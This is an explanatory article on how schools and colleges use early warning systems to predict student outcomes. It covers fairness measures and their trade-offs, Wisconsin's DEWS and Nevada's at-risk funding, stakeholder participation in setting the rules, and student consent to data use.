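# Participatory Governance of Student Data and Fairness Criteria in Educational AI

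## How schools predict student outcomes and what there is to decide

An early warning system uses student records to estimate who is likely to fail, drop out or graduate late, so that staff can step in. School districts, colleges and some US states run such systems. Wisconsin's system ranks students accurately, but its fairness is disputed. Other data-driven systems place new college students in courses or assign children to schools. All of these systems have rules that somebody has to choose, such as which records count, what the system predicts, how large a gap between groups is tolerable and who gets help. Usually a vendor, a state agency or an administrator chooses them. Participatory governance is the attempt to include the other people who live or work with the rules: students, families, teachers and advisers. These people and the administrators are the system's stakeholders.

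### From student records to a list of names

Many current systems are trained on former students' records. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (Gillani, Eynon and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a school system that wants to predict grade averages. Its analysts supply a program with past students' records (attendance, test scores, demographic details) and the grade average each student later earned. The program repeatedly predicts these averages, measures its error, and adjusts the weight on each kind of record. The final weights turn a current student's records into a score. For dropout, the known result is a yes or a no, and the score is typically a probability.

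This procedure does not identify causes. Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, point out that admission test scores predict college grades, but a preparation course that raised a student's test score would not necessarily raise their grades to match. Similarly, a risk score picks out students who resemble earlier dropouts, but staff still have to find out what is wrong and what would help.

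Simpler systems do not learn a model from data. *A practitioner's guide to implementing early warning systems* (Frazelle and Nagel, 2015), written for the US Department of Education, describes school systems that track attendance, behaviour and course performance and mark a student as off track when one of these falls below a threshold.

A score affects students only after someone sets a cut-off, which determines who the system flags as at risk. Nevada applies a cut-off statewide, using scores from Infinite Campus, the company behind its student information system. According to *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025), the company's model combines about 70 data points on each student's academic performance, attendance, behaviour, and home and economic stability, and the state flags students in the lowest fifth of scores. Scores run from 50 to 150, with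 lower scores meaning a smaller chance of graduating on time, and The Nevada Independent reported a cut-off of 72. Each flagged student brings their district extra money, $3,294 per student in the 2025 fiscal year, unless the student already counts as an English learner or qualifies for special education.

More often, staff receive the flag as a name on a list. Frazelle and Nagel describe a school team that spends five to ten minutes on each flagged student. When a student is newly flagged, the team reviews the indicators behind the flag, then assigns a staff member, chooses a form of help and sets a date for checking progress. In Houston, the teams have met weekly and have included clerks and police officers as well as teachers and counsellors.

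McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, illustrate the college version with an adviser who opens her dashboard in the first weeks of the autumn term and finds forty flagged students. She is a composite, drawn from fieldwork at a public college in Ontario. Over the next month she will arrange meetings, support plans, tutoring and advice on financial aid. One of the forty is a nineteen-year-old, the first in her family to attend college, whose postal code, funding source and family history account for most of her risk score. She is managing well. This is a false alarm: a flagged student who would have succeeded. It uses up one of the adviser's meetings, and to the student it can feel like an official judgement that she does not belong. Meanwhile an international student is struggling with coursework in his third language. International students at the college have mostly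 finished their programmes, so the model gives him a good score and the adviser first hears of him when he fails to register for the winter term. He is a missed student, one who was not on the list but went on to struggle or leave. (Papers differ over which outcome they call positive, so "false positive" can mean either error. For McConvey and colleagues it means the missed student.)

### The decisions inside the system

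Between the records and the adviser's first email lie at least seven decisions.

| Decision | What it settles | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome predicted | Failing a course, dropping out, graduating late | The vendor, or a state that commissions the system |
| Data used | Which records feed the score | The vendor, from records the school already holds |
| Groups compared | Whose results an audit sets side by side | The analysts who run the audit, if there is one |
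| Fairness measure | What counts as equal treatment in that comparison | The analysts who run the audit, if there is one |
| Cut-off | How many students get a flag, and which | The school, college or state, often following a vendor or a guide |
| Response | A meeting, tutoring, a letter, extra funding | Advisers or a school team; for funding, the state |
| Right of appeal | Whether a student can see a flag and contest it | The institution, where such a right exists |

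Under the vendor contracts that McConvey and colleagues describe, the company controls the predicted outcome, the records and the training of the model, and the college controls only the cut-off and the response. Schools that build on public guidance also adopt choices made by others. The American Institutes for Research (AIR), a US research organisation, offers an early warning tool with predefined outcomes, indicators and thresholds, according to AIR's *From Accountability to Prevention* (2015). Districts without a finished tool have to choose indicators themselves and, according to AIR's *District Guide for Creating Indicators for Early Warning Systems*, trust that a cut point found elsewhere also holds in their own community. Frazelle and Nagel warn that districts often don't check whether it does.

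Choosing which outcome to predict takes a good deal of judgement. Kizilcec and Lee argue that a college that predicts grades adopts a narrow idea of success and inherits any bias in the grading. A college that predicts dropout assumes that the students most likely to leave are the ones who most need help, which is far from certain. The choice had large consequences in Nevada, which stopped relying on the usual signs of poverty and began to fund schools by students' predicted chance of graduating on time. The state's count of at-risk students fell by more than 200,000, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald.

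Choices about data can also shut students out in less visible ways. Kizilcec and Lee give the example of an admissions model that uses grades from Advanced Placement courses, college-level classes that some American high schools offer. Applicants whose schools don't offer these classes have no such grades to submit, and they come disproportionately from low-income districts. Nevada's records include immigrant status, absences, lateness and changes of home address, according to the Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm*.

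An audit can compare only groups that someone has named. Anti-discrimination law lists protected attributes such as race, sex and disability. Kizilcec and Lee recommend naming the groups in advance, and they cite researchers who looked beyond these attributes, including one team that compared urban, suburban and rural students and another that compared fast and slow learners.

The cut-off has caused the most open argument in Nevada. According to the Nevada Department of Education's *The Use of GRAD Score to Identify At-Risk Weighted Funding*, state law defines at-risk pupils as the fifth of pupils who most need additional help to graduate, and lets the State Board of Education decide how to measure need. The founder of Infinite Campus told Education Week (2024) that states are free to draw their own lines: "We build the tool, we create the number." Nevada kept the company's percentiles. A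 percentile cut-off flags the same share of students each year, whether students overall are doing better or worse. Educate Nevada Now's *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* calls the line arbitrary and objects that students lose the funding just as it begins to work. Nearly 17,000 students lost the designation between the 2022/23 and 2023/24 school years because their scores no longer fell below the line. Tanner and colleagues accept that flagging a small group makes budgets unstable, but they consider the score better targeted than a broad category such as family poverty, and note that flagging more students would spread a fixed budget more thinly. A more accurate score would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about how to divide money.

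Schools also have to decide when to respond to a prediction. *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data* (2026) presents a method for estimating dropout risk each week from students' activity on a course website. A college can then simulate different rules for when to contact students and check whether a rule would widen the gap in persistence between men and women or between disabled and other students. The simulation assumes the effects of contact, so it can compare rules but cannot show that any of them works.

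How to handle appeals is the decision institutions most easily neglect to make. McConvey and colleagues discuss students who can neither see nor contest the errors made about them. In Nevada, the company treats how its model works as proprietary, and a family that cannot learn why a child's score changed has little basis for an appeal.

### Five measures of fairness

Tanner and colleagues found that Nevada's system flagged 46% of Black students, 23% of Hispanic students, 9% of White students and 4% of Asian students. Whether those rates are unfair depends on what is compared, and researchers have proposed several comparisons. In the formulas below, D = 1 means that the system flags a student, Y = 1 means that the student later drops out, and a and b are two groups of students. P(D = 1 | a) is the share of group a that the system flags.

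Equal flag rates, also known as demographic parity, statistical parity or independence, means that the same share of each group gets a flag:

P(D = 1 | a) = P(D = 1 | b)

Nevada's system fails this test by a wide margin. Kizilcec and Lee acknowledge that the measure is attractive because it matches the long-term hope that all groups will persist at equal rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections. First, a decision-maker can satisfy the measure by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. Second, where groups differ in how often they drop out, even perfect predictions violate it.

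Hardt and colleagues proposed two alternatives that compare only people with the same eventual outcome. Equal opportunity, applied to a flag that brings help, means that future dropouts have the same chance of a flag in both groups, so that neither has a larger share of missed students among them:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, b)

Hardt and colleagues defined equal opportunity for people with the desirable outcome, such as borrowers who will repay and therefore deserve a loan. An analyst who codes finishing college as the positive outcome and applies the same formula will equalise the rate of false alarms across groups, but the rate of missed students may still differ. Coding dropping out as the positive outcome would equalise the rate of missed students instead, so two colleges could both report "equal opportunity" while equalising opposite errors.

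Equalized odds (separation, in some papers) removes the ambiguity by requiring both. It keeps the condition above and adds the matching one for students who would have succeeded, so that false alarms are equally common among them:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, b)

Predictive parity starts from the flag instead of the outcome. Among flagged students, the same share must go on to drop out in each group:

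P(Y = 1 | D = 1, a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, b)

When flags are equally reliable for every group, a teacher can read them the same way for any student. Kizilcec and Lee call this sufficiency and show how little it can guarantee. If 25% of men and 50% of women will drop out, a system could flag every man and a small group of women, a quarter of whom will drop out. Its flags would be right 25% of the time for both sexes, but nearly all the women who need help would go without it.

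Calibration applies the same idea along the whole range of scores. Students with the same score S must drop out at the same rate whatever their group, for every value s that the score can take:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, b)

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses a stricter version of calibration, in which the score must also match the actual dropout rate. For example, 30% of the students with a score of 0.3 drop out in each group. Chouldechova (2017) observes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that calibration does not ensure predictive parity, because students above the cut-off may cluster just over it in one group and far above it in the other.

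All five measures compare groups, but a fairness rule can also compare individuals. Nevada's score raised the question, reported in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, of whether a girl should be rated lower risk than a boy with the same academic and behavioural troubles just because girls do better overall. Anyone who answers no is appealing to individual fairness, the principle that similar students should get similar treatment. Applying this principle requires first deciding what makes two students similar.

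A usable fairness criterion specifies both a measure and the largest gap allowed between groups on that measure, because real groups almost never match exactly.

### Why no system can satisfy them all

In a hypothetical college, 40 of 100 evening students and 10 of 100 day students will drop out. The share of a group that has the predicted outcome is its base rate, here 40% and 10%. The college's system satisfies equalized odds exactly because it flags 80% of the future dropouts in each group and wrongly flags 20% of the other students in each group.

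| | Evening students | Day students |
|---|---|---|
| Future dropouts | 40 | 10 |
| Future dropouts with a flag | 32 | 8 |
| Missed students | 8 | 2 |
| False alarms | 12 | 18 |
| All flagged students | 44 | 26 |
| Share of flagged students who drop out | 73% | 31% |

With equal error rates, the model flags 44% of evening students and 26% of day students, and its flags are less reliable for day students. Most flagged evening students are in trouble, while more than two in three flagged day students are doing fine.

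To make day flags as reliable as evening flags while still finding 8 of the 10 day dropouts, the college would have to cut false alarms among day students from 18 to 3, since 8 out of 11 is 73%. Then about 3% of the day students who would have stayed (3 of 90) would get a false alarm, compared with 20% of the evening students who would have stayed, making the risk six times as high for the evening students. Alternatively, the college could split its 70 flags evenly, 35 to each group. Even with perfect predictions, at least 25 of the day flags would then be false alarms, because only 10 day students will drop out, and at least 5 evening dropouts would get no flag.

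Chouldechova proved that the conflict is general. Write p for a group's base rate, r for the share of its flagged students who drop out, and m for the share of its dropouts whom the system misses. Then

false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/r × (1 − m)

For the evening students this gives 0.4/0.6 × 12/32 × 0.8 = 0.2, and for the day students 0.1/0.9 × 18/8 × 0.8 = 0.2, as expected. If r and m are the same in two groups and p differs, the false-alarm rates must differ, unless the system's flags are never wrong. Her example was COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had shown that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than White ones to be labelled high-risk. The company that developed COMPAS replied that its labels were equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were numerically correct. In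 the data, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so a tool with equally reliable labels could not have had equal error rates.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result about the scores themselves. They considered three conditions: calibration in their strict sense, the same average score in both groups among people who have the outcome, and likewise among people who do not. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Under strict calibration, a group's average score equals its base rate p. If y is the average score of its dropouts and x the average score of its other students, then p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). The multiplier p/(1 − p) is 2/3 for the evening students and 1/9 for the day students, so the same x and y can fit both groups only if y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction.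 Satisfying the three conditions even approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem holds for any method of producing scores, so a committee of teachers estimating risks from paper files would face the same conflict.

A school therefore has to give something up, and choosing a measure is a value judgement about whose losses matter most, which mathematics cannot settle. Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one." The choice depends largely on what happens after a student is flagged. If the flag brings tutoring, the students it misses are harmed most, so there is a strong case for equal opportunity in the sense above. If it lowers teachers' expectations or closes off a course, false alarms matter more. Chouldechova's analysis of harm covers only penalties, and she notes that it does not address tools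 meant to direct help.

Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond "Fairness"*, agree that the choice of fairness measure is socio-political but think it comes too late. A system can have equal error rates across groups and still predict something not worth predicting, or something students never wanted anyone to predict. On this view, people should debate which outcome to predict, and whether the system should exist, before they debate the fairness measure.

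### Degrees of participation

People can agree that a decision rests on values and still disagree about who should make it. An elected school board could claim the right, and so could the teachers who use the list. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, find two kinds of reason for involving the people affected. The first is instrumental, because these people know things that designers do not, and the result will suit them better. The second is moral, because people should have a say in what governs them, whether or not the result improves. Only the instrumental reason depends on evidence that participation improves the result.

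Participation also comes in degrees, as in the choice of a cut-off. A college may only inform students that it scores them and what the cut-off is. If it consults them, it asks for their views but is free to ignore those views. Under co-decision, it cannot adopt the cut-off without the stakeholders' agreement. Under stakeholder control, students, families or staff decide, and they may choose to have no early warning system.

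Delgado and colleagues use a similar scale, whose modes are consult, include, collaborate and own. It builds on older scales such as Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, which ends in citizen control. The middle modes describe how much people contribute to a design, not whether they get a vote. Stakeholders who "collaborate" may draft several candidate designs and have no power over which one the organisation selects, so co-decision is a stricter test than collaboration. Delgado and colleagues also ask why participation is needed, what is open to discussion, who takes part and in what form, since a project can be open in one of these respects and closed in another. For example, the school teams in Frazelle and Nagel's guide may include members of parent and student organisations, but as advisers who report how the system is working, and the guide gives them no power to block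 a rule.

Delgado and colleagues then examined 80 research papers, from many fields, that described participatory work on AI. All 80 projects let stakeholders shape the user interface. Only 8 let them influence the type of model, the features it used, its objective or its cut-offs, and none let them rule out AI as the solution. Project leaders chose most of the participants in 74 of the 80, and 18 went back to the same people more than once. These projects were meant to be participatory, so ordinary practice is unlikely to be more open. In interviews, researchers blamed short timelines, funding and instructions from above. One who worked on public services said that children are stakeholders but the law does not regard them as capable of making such decisions, a difficulty that schools share.

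Published examples of participatory design are even rarer in higher education. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Decision-Making in Higher Education* (McConvey, Guha and Kuzminykh, 2023) examined 62 papers, published between 2012 and 2022, that proposed algorithms using student data. Three took a participatory approach, all for advice on courses and study paths. Their methods ranged from a study of users' needs to research carried out jointly with academic advisers. None of the 19 papers on predicting retention or dropout involved stakeholders in the design. Of the 62 papers, 27 used at least one protected attribute as an input. The review drew on a single computing library and covers algorithms that researchers proposed, not those that colleges bought or built, so there may well have been consultation that was never published. Even so, the research that system builders learn from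 gave them almost no worked examples of participatory design.

### What participation might change

Stakeholders who take part might most directly affect which rules are chosen. A panel of students and advisers may settle on a different cut-off or fairness measure than administrators would have picked alone. Participation might also affect the system that gets built, but a rule changed on paper may not reach the system, for instance when a vendor will not drop a data source that families object to. Participation might also affect trust, even if the rules and the system stay the same. Students may accept a system more readily after a hearing that changed nothing, or lose confidence in one once they learn how it works.

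The last is students' own results: grades, persistence and graduation. Participation affects these only indirectly, because a fairer list helps students only if the support that follows works. In their 2023 review, McConvey and colleagues found that few papers considered what support would follow a prediction. One had examined the effect of such support and found no evidence that more students stayed.

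## Wisconsin's dropout warning system: accurate ranking, disputed fairness

Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction ran the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) from 2012 to 2023. The department built the system, chose its data and cut-off, and delivered the results to schools. Few early warning systems are as well documented. The department gave researchers nearly a decade of scores and graduation results, and journalists asked students and school staff what they thought of the labels.

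### A state system that schools could ignore

Wisconsin has one of the highest graduation rates in the United States and some of the widest racial gaps. *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), from The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, traces DEWS to a failed budget request. In 2011 the department asked for $20 million to send directly to struggling districts. The governor instead cut nearly $800 million from state school funding, and the department began piloting DEWS the following year. Officials hoped that schools could step in early enough to help if they knew by sixth grade which students were likely to drop out.

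Knowles, who designed the system, relied on records that the state already required schools to report (*Of Needles and Haystacks*, 2015). The system uses more than 40 data points, according to *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023). Many describe the student: attendance, state test scores, suspensions, changes of school, race, gender, disability, and eligibility for free or reduced-price lunch, which indicates family income. Others describe the student's year group, such as its average test scores and the share of students who are not White. Each year, the department trained a new model for each grade on the five most recent cohorts with known graduation results.

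The model gave each middle-school student a score from 0 to 100, meant as the percentage chance of graduating from high school within four years. High school counsellors mainly used the scores to sort incoming ninth-graders. Staff saw a coloured label beside each name, which depended on the score S, a margin of error e and a cut-off of 78.5:

- red (high risk): S + e < 78.5
- yellow (moderate risk): 78.5 lies between S − e and S + e
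- green (low risk): S − e > 78.5

The department set the cut-off at 78.5 early in the programme to balance the number of students in each category, but schools could choose their own, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*. The margin was about 3 points for most students, so with the default cut-off a red label usually meant a score below about 75.5. Each year about 11% of students got red and 6% got yellow.

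The department recommended that schools attend to red-label students first but did not require any response. Clune and Knowles (2016), in *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools*, wrote that the policy often had "just enough power to reach the threshold of the school". They also cited an unpublished study of middle-school principals, which found that the link between the scores and help for students was weaker than it could be. One superintendent told The Markup, "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'" A red label could lead to tutoring in one district, but middle schools in Racine once used the scores to choose students for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included moving disruptive students to a separate classroom.

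It is unclear how many schools used the labels. In an informal survey by The Markup, 38% of the 80 districts that responded said they did. Perdomo and colleagues examined the department's logs for 2018 to 2021 and found that about two-thirds of districts logged in at least once a year, with heavier use in larger districts and those with lower graduation rates. The logins do not show whether anyone acted on what they saw.

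Staff may not have known what went into a score either. The Markup found that the department's guide for schools did not mention race, gender or lunch status as inputs. The dashboard page lists attendance, suspensions, moves, test scores and "a combination of student demographic attributes". Staff in Cudahy, a district near Milwaukee, first told The Markup that counsellors were excited about the resource, but the superintendent changed her view after reading the findings.

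### Accurate ranking and frequent false alarms

The Markup reported that DEWS was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time. Perdomo and colleagues described much the same fact when they concluded that DEWS sorted students accurately.

Perdomo and colleagues followed about 215,000 eighth-graders in four cohorts. Nearly 97% of students labeled green graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled yellow and about 70% of those labeled red. Applying these rates to 1,000 students, with labels in their usual proportions, gives roughly the following.

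| Label | Students | Graduated on time | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 110 | 77 | 33 |
| Yellow | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Green | 830 | 805 | 25 |

Students with red labels were about ten times as likely as those with green labels not to graduate on time, so the ranking is informative. But 77 of the 110 students with red labels graduated on time. Only about half of the students who did not graduate on time had red labels, and 25 of the rest had green labels.

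Most false alarms follow from where the department put the cut-off. A student whose score of 75 is exactly right has a three in four chance of graduating but still gets a red label. Schools can reasonably read red as "more likely than most to need help", but they will be wrong most of the time if they read it as "will drop out". The Markup found that staff had little training in the difference.

The scores also understated students' chances of graduating. The ranking was still sound, since students with higher scores did graduate more often. If one student who graduated on time and one who did not were picked at random, there was an 80% chance that the on-time graduate had the higher score. Knowles had estimated 86% when he built the system.

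### Two complaints about race

The Markup also reported that DEWS was wrong significantly more often about Black and Hispanic students than about White students. The gaps usually quoted, 42 percentage points for Black students and 18 for Hispanic students, come from the department's internal 2021 analysis, which The Markup obtained. The department therefore knew of the gaps two years before the public did. Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts* credits both figures to researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, where Perdomo worked at the time, but Perdomo and colleagues report neither.

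Perdomo and colleagues found a different problem when they compared the scores of students who graduated at the same rate. Among groups with an 80% graduation rate, White students had scores of around 35 and non-White students around 60. Both scores were too low, and the one for non-White students was closer to the actual rate. But a school that prioritized students with the lowest scores would reach White students before non-White students who were equally at risk. This pattern held across the whole range of scores. Students with disabilities and students from low-income families could lose priority in a similar way. The racial comparison combines Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American students, so it may hide differences among them.

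The department's analysis suggests that too many Black students got red labels, while Perdomo and colleagues suggest that non-White students ranked too low on the list for help. These findings can both be true if the 42-point gap is between the shares of each group's eventual graduates who had a red label. This reading is likelier because the alternative, that red labels were less reliable for Black students, fits badly with Perdomo and colleagues' data, in which White students graduated more often than non-White students with the same score. In the year before The Markup's report, 94% of White students and 71% of Black students graduated on time. A gap that wide tends to produce more false alarms in the group that graduates less often.

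Calibrating the scores across groups, as Perdomo and colleagues recommend, would have corrected one fairness problem but worsened the other if the department had kept the total number of red labels the same. Some labels would have moved from White to non-White students, and because most students with red labels graduate, this would have added false alarms among non-White students. Whether the change would have been worthwhile depends on how a red label affected the student who got it.

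### Whether the label helped

Comparing graduation rates by colour cannot answer this, because students with red labels were at greater risk to begin with. Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. A student whose score plus margin came to 78.4 got a red label and one at 78.6 got yellow. Two such students are otherwise almost identical, and it is close to chance which side each lands on. If those on the red side go on to graduate clearly more often, the label, with whatever help or discouragement followed from it, is the likely reason. With Y = 1 for a student who graduates on time, the quantity is

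effect = E[Y(red) − Y(yellow) | S + e = 78.5]

To estimate the red label's effect on graduation, the researchers took the 1,888 students within one point of the cut-off, in districts that logged in at least once a year, and fitted a line to the graduation rates on each side. At the cut-off, the line for students labelled red was 4.8 percentage points higher. This would be a large benefit, roughly the difference in graduation rates between a school at the 35th percentile in Wisconsin and one at the 85th. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 12 points, so the data are compatible with a large gain, no effect or slight harm. Doubling the window around the cut-off halved the estimate, to 2.4 points. The estimate for non-White students alone was 1.8 points, with an even wider interval.

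The Markup, working from findings the researchers shared before publication, reported that DEWS had "no effect" on graduation rates. That is stronger than the evidence allows. By September 2023, the same outlet's *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* (García Mathewson, 2023) reported more carefully that the researchers could not rule out an effect of zero.

The design also compares red with yellow labels only for borderline students, so it can't show what happened to a student with a score of 30, or whether Wisconsin would have done better with no system. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and money to use the labels to help students, though they did not test this.

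### Ranking schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues, whose paper appeared in June 2025 at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, also asked whether the state needed individual scores at all. They trained two new models on the same students. One used all the data, including each student's race, attendance and test scores. The other used only data on the student's surroundings, such as the size and average test scores of the year group, the district's spending per student and the area's median income. They then selected the 11% of students each model ranked most at risk in a test set of about 40,000.

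Of the students the full model picked, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those the surroundings-only model picked. The full model was better at finding future dropouts, but Perdomo and colleagues argue that the difference would not matter in practice. Suppose help raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 points, unless the student is already almost certain to graduate. Almost nobody in either group is, so helping 100 students from either one would produce about five more graduates.

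Ranking schools rather than individual students works in Wisconsin because its districts are so segregated by income and race. Students at the same school tend to have similar chances of graduating, and adding all the individual data to the model cut its prediction error by only about 10%. Five high schools out of more than 500 account for a tenth of the state's dropouts. More than 90% of their students qualify for free or reduced-price lunch, and over two-thirds are Black or Hispanic. Ranking schools would also let the state pay for improvements that flagging individual students can't provide, such as smaller classes and better buildings.

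The argument depends heavily on the assumption that help adds the same number of points to every student's chance of graduating. If help instead rescued a fixed share of the students who would otherwise have failed to graduate, the full model's list would do about a fifth better, because it contains 39 such students per hundred and the other list 32. Struggling students in successful districts also lose priority under the surroundings-only model, as Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge. About 10% of students in the test set fell outside that model's high-risk group even though the full model put their chance of graduating below 90%. The researchers reply that these students attend schools with more staff time to notice them. They also warn against applying the result to places with a different social geography, such as New York City. The comparison is a calculation from past records, so it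 can't show what would happen if a state tried the approach.

Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union told García Mathewson that aggregate data, where they are good enough for the purpose, can protect civil rights, fairness and privacy together. The case for privacy is strong because the state would no longer have to score individual children. The model based only on students' surroundings still used the racial make-up of year groups and districts, so it did not exclude race entirely.

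### What two students wanted

Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, Black students at Cudahy High School, learned of DEWS when a reporter from The Markup contacted them. Townsend later wrote, in an essay with Newton, that the state should use such data to improve "higher-risk" areas, like the schools she had attended on the north side of Milwaukee, instead of labelling children. Her proposal is very close to that of Perdomo and colleagues, who favour ranking schools because it would work as well with less data. Townsend's reason was that she objected to what a label implies about the person who carries it.

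Newton went further and thought it was wrong for the state to predict anything about students. He wanted schools to help those who needed it, for example with housing. He wrote that the words "high risk" do nothing to motivate a student who is already struggling. Ranking schools would remove the personal label but would still be a prediction, so it would meet only part of his objection.

A journalist chose the two students to interview, and they learned about the system and its error rates at the same time, so they cannot speak for all Wisconsin students. Still, their views bear on decisions about which nobody had consulted them. By the time of the essay, Newton was the student representative on his district's school board. That seat might have given him a say in how Cudahy's schools used the labels, but the state chose the data and the outcome to predict.

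### The pause

On 12 October 2023, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew DEWS scores from its dashboards, along with scores from a related system that predicted college readiness. In a letter to districts, it said it was pausing both systems to explore "data tools that meet the current needs of school staff" and students. The letter did not mention race, accuracy or The Markup.

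The pause came six months after The Markup's investigation, but the department had other reasons to reconsider, including its own 2021 analysis and a study, based on data it had supplied, that questioned the need for individual scores. A spokesman told García Mathewson in September 2023 that the department was already studying its early warning systems and had heard concerns for some time. In public, it had defended DEWS. "It's math that reflects our systems," a spokeswoman had told The Markup, adding that the department needed such tools because the education system was itself racist.

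In August 2026 the department's DEWS page still carried a notice that it was "evaluating the future" of the two systems. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash Release Notes Archive* does not mention a return in its dashboard updates from August 2025 to January 2026. On-time graduation in the state rose again in 2024–25, but it had also been rising before the pause, so the trend is weak evidence of whether DEWS helped. The department has told districts to rely on local data to prevent dropouts, so they have to choose their own indicators and cut-offs.

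## Deciding which student data may be used

Wisconsin's dropout model used race, but the state's guide for schools did not mention this. A data-use rule has to state whether a model may use race, what each record is for, who may see it, how long the school keeps it and whether a student can refuse.

Student Explorer, an early warning system at the University of Michigan, takes marks from Canvas, the university's course website, and shows advisers a red, yellow or green symbol according to whether a student is below, near or above the class average. Sun, Mhaidli and colleagues interviewed 20 students, 8 advisers and 4 developers about the system in 2017 and 2018 for *Taking Student Data for Granted?*. The records were incomplete because some teachers did not use Canvas and others posted marks late. One student's Portuguese course kept about 20% of its marks in other online tools. The developers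 built the system for advisers of students on probation, but other advisers gradually gained access. One student found it strange that developers could see the records.

This leaves open how long the university should keep the data. In a later Michigan survey (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021, *Disparities in Students’ Propensity to Consent to Learning Analytics*), one student wondered whether the data would "just sit in a database" after serving its first purpose.

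A right to refuse can mean that students may keep their records out of a model's training data, decline to get a score, or accept a score but keep it from advisers. A student who refuses only the training can still be flagged for help, which isn't possible without a score.

### What students accept

None of the 20 students had heard of Student Explorer before their interviews. Yet in 2017 Michigan had adopted principles, including transparency, for learning analytics (the use of student data to understand and improve learning). Some advisers told Sun and colleagues that students should know about the system, but none thought it was their job to tell them.

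Most of the students trusted advisers with their academic records but wanted a say in how the system used those records, such as being asked for permission or being able to opt out. A few opposed opt-outs, either because missing records would weaken the system or because asking everyone seemed too much trouble. One student described trusting the university as partly "resignation", since it had the data anyway. One adviser wanted to keep access "no matter what a student says". Most of these students saw advisers about course requirements rather than poor marks, so students at real risk may feel differently.

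Students are much less accepting of data collection when it involves a camera. In *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 132 Australian university students six videos of imagined study software that either gave a hint or called a teacher. Two videos did not mention monitoring. In the other four, the software tracked students' gaze or read emotions from their faces. Agreement that the software would make learning easier fell from 3.6 to 2.6 on a five-point scale once students knew about the monitoring, and anxiety rose from 3.0 to 4.2. Students found gaze tracking no more acceptable than emotion reading. The videos without monitoring always came first, so the order may explain part of the change, but 78 students also wrote that they felt uncomfortable about being constantly observed.

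Students also cared about who saw the result. Even without monitoring, they expected to feel much more anxious if the software called a teacher than if it gave them a private hint (3.8 versus 2.2). Some feared embarrassment in front of classmates, and others wanted to decide for themselves when to ask for help.

Han and colleagues then asked students to choose between pairs of ethical concerns. Students picked a lack of choice about the technology 515 times and a lack of control over private information 462 times, but unequal treatment only 240 times. The students may know little about algorithmic bias, or they may care more about avoiding the monitoring than about being treated equally under it. A committee that based its priorities on such a ranking could neglect bias, which may harm only a minority of the people surveyed.

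*A decade later*, a 2026 conference study, is more relevant to early warning systems, few of which use cameras. Its 369 participants watched videos of systems that described students' work, predicted results or recommended what to do. They liked the predictive system least and were generally unwilling to share personal data with any of the systems.

*Data sharing in learning analytics* (Longin, Briceno and Poquet, 2025) found that group discussion changed people's willingness to share data. Participants also raised different points about data on how they studied than about data on their results. The researchers propose "interactive consent", in which people discuss a request before they answer it. If they are right, a survey that collects quick answers is a poor guide to the rule students would choose after discussion.

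### Consent, opt-outs and collective rules

A school can ask each student for permission, include everyone who does not object, or let a body with student members set one rule for all.

| Arrangement | What it protects | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Individual consent | Each student's control over their own records | Students who never answer drop out of the data, and some groups answer less often |
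| Opt-out | Students who object, while keeping most records | Students who have not heard of the system cannot object, and those who do may lose help |
| Collective rule | Everyone, including students who never read a notice | It binds students who disagree, and student members may be outvoted or unrepresentative |

Jones, in *Learning analytics and higher education*, argues for individual consent, reasoning that privacy means control over information about oneself. But how much data a school can use under a consent rule depends largely on how it treats students who don't respond. Li and colleagues emailed 4,000 Michigan students to ask whether they would hypothetically let the university use their data for learning analytics. Only 272 answered, and 197 of them agreed. About 4% of Black students answered, compared with 9% of White students, and women answered more often than men. Among those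 who answered, agreement did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity.

If these answers had been binding, an opt-in rule would have kept the records of 6.4% of the White students and 2.5% of the Black students, while an opt-out rule would have kept those of about 98% of each group. A real request, perhaps made at enrolment, would get more answers, but the default could still matter more than students' preferences.

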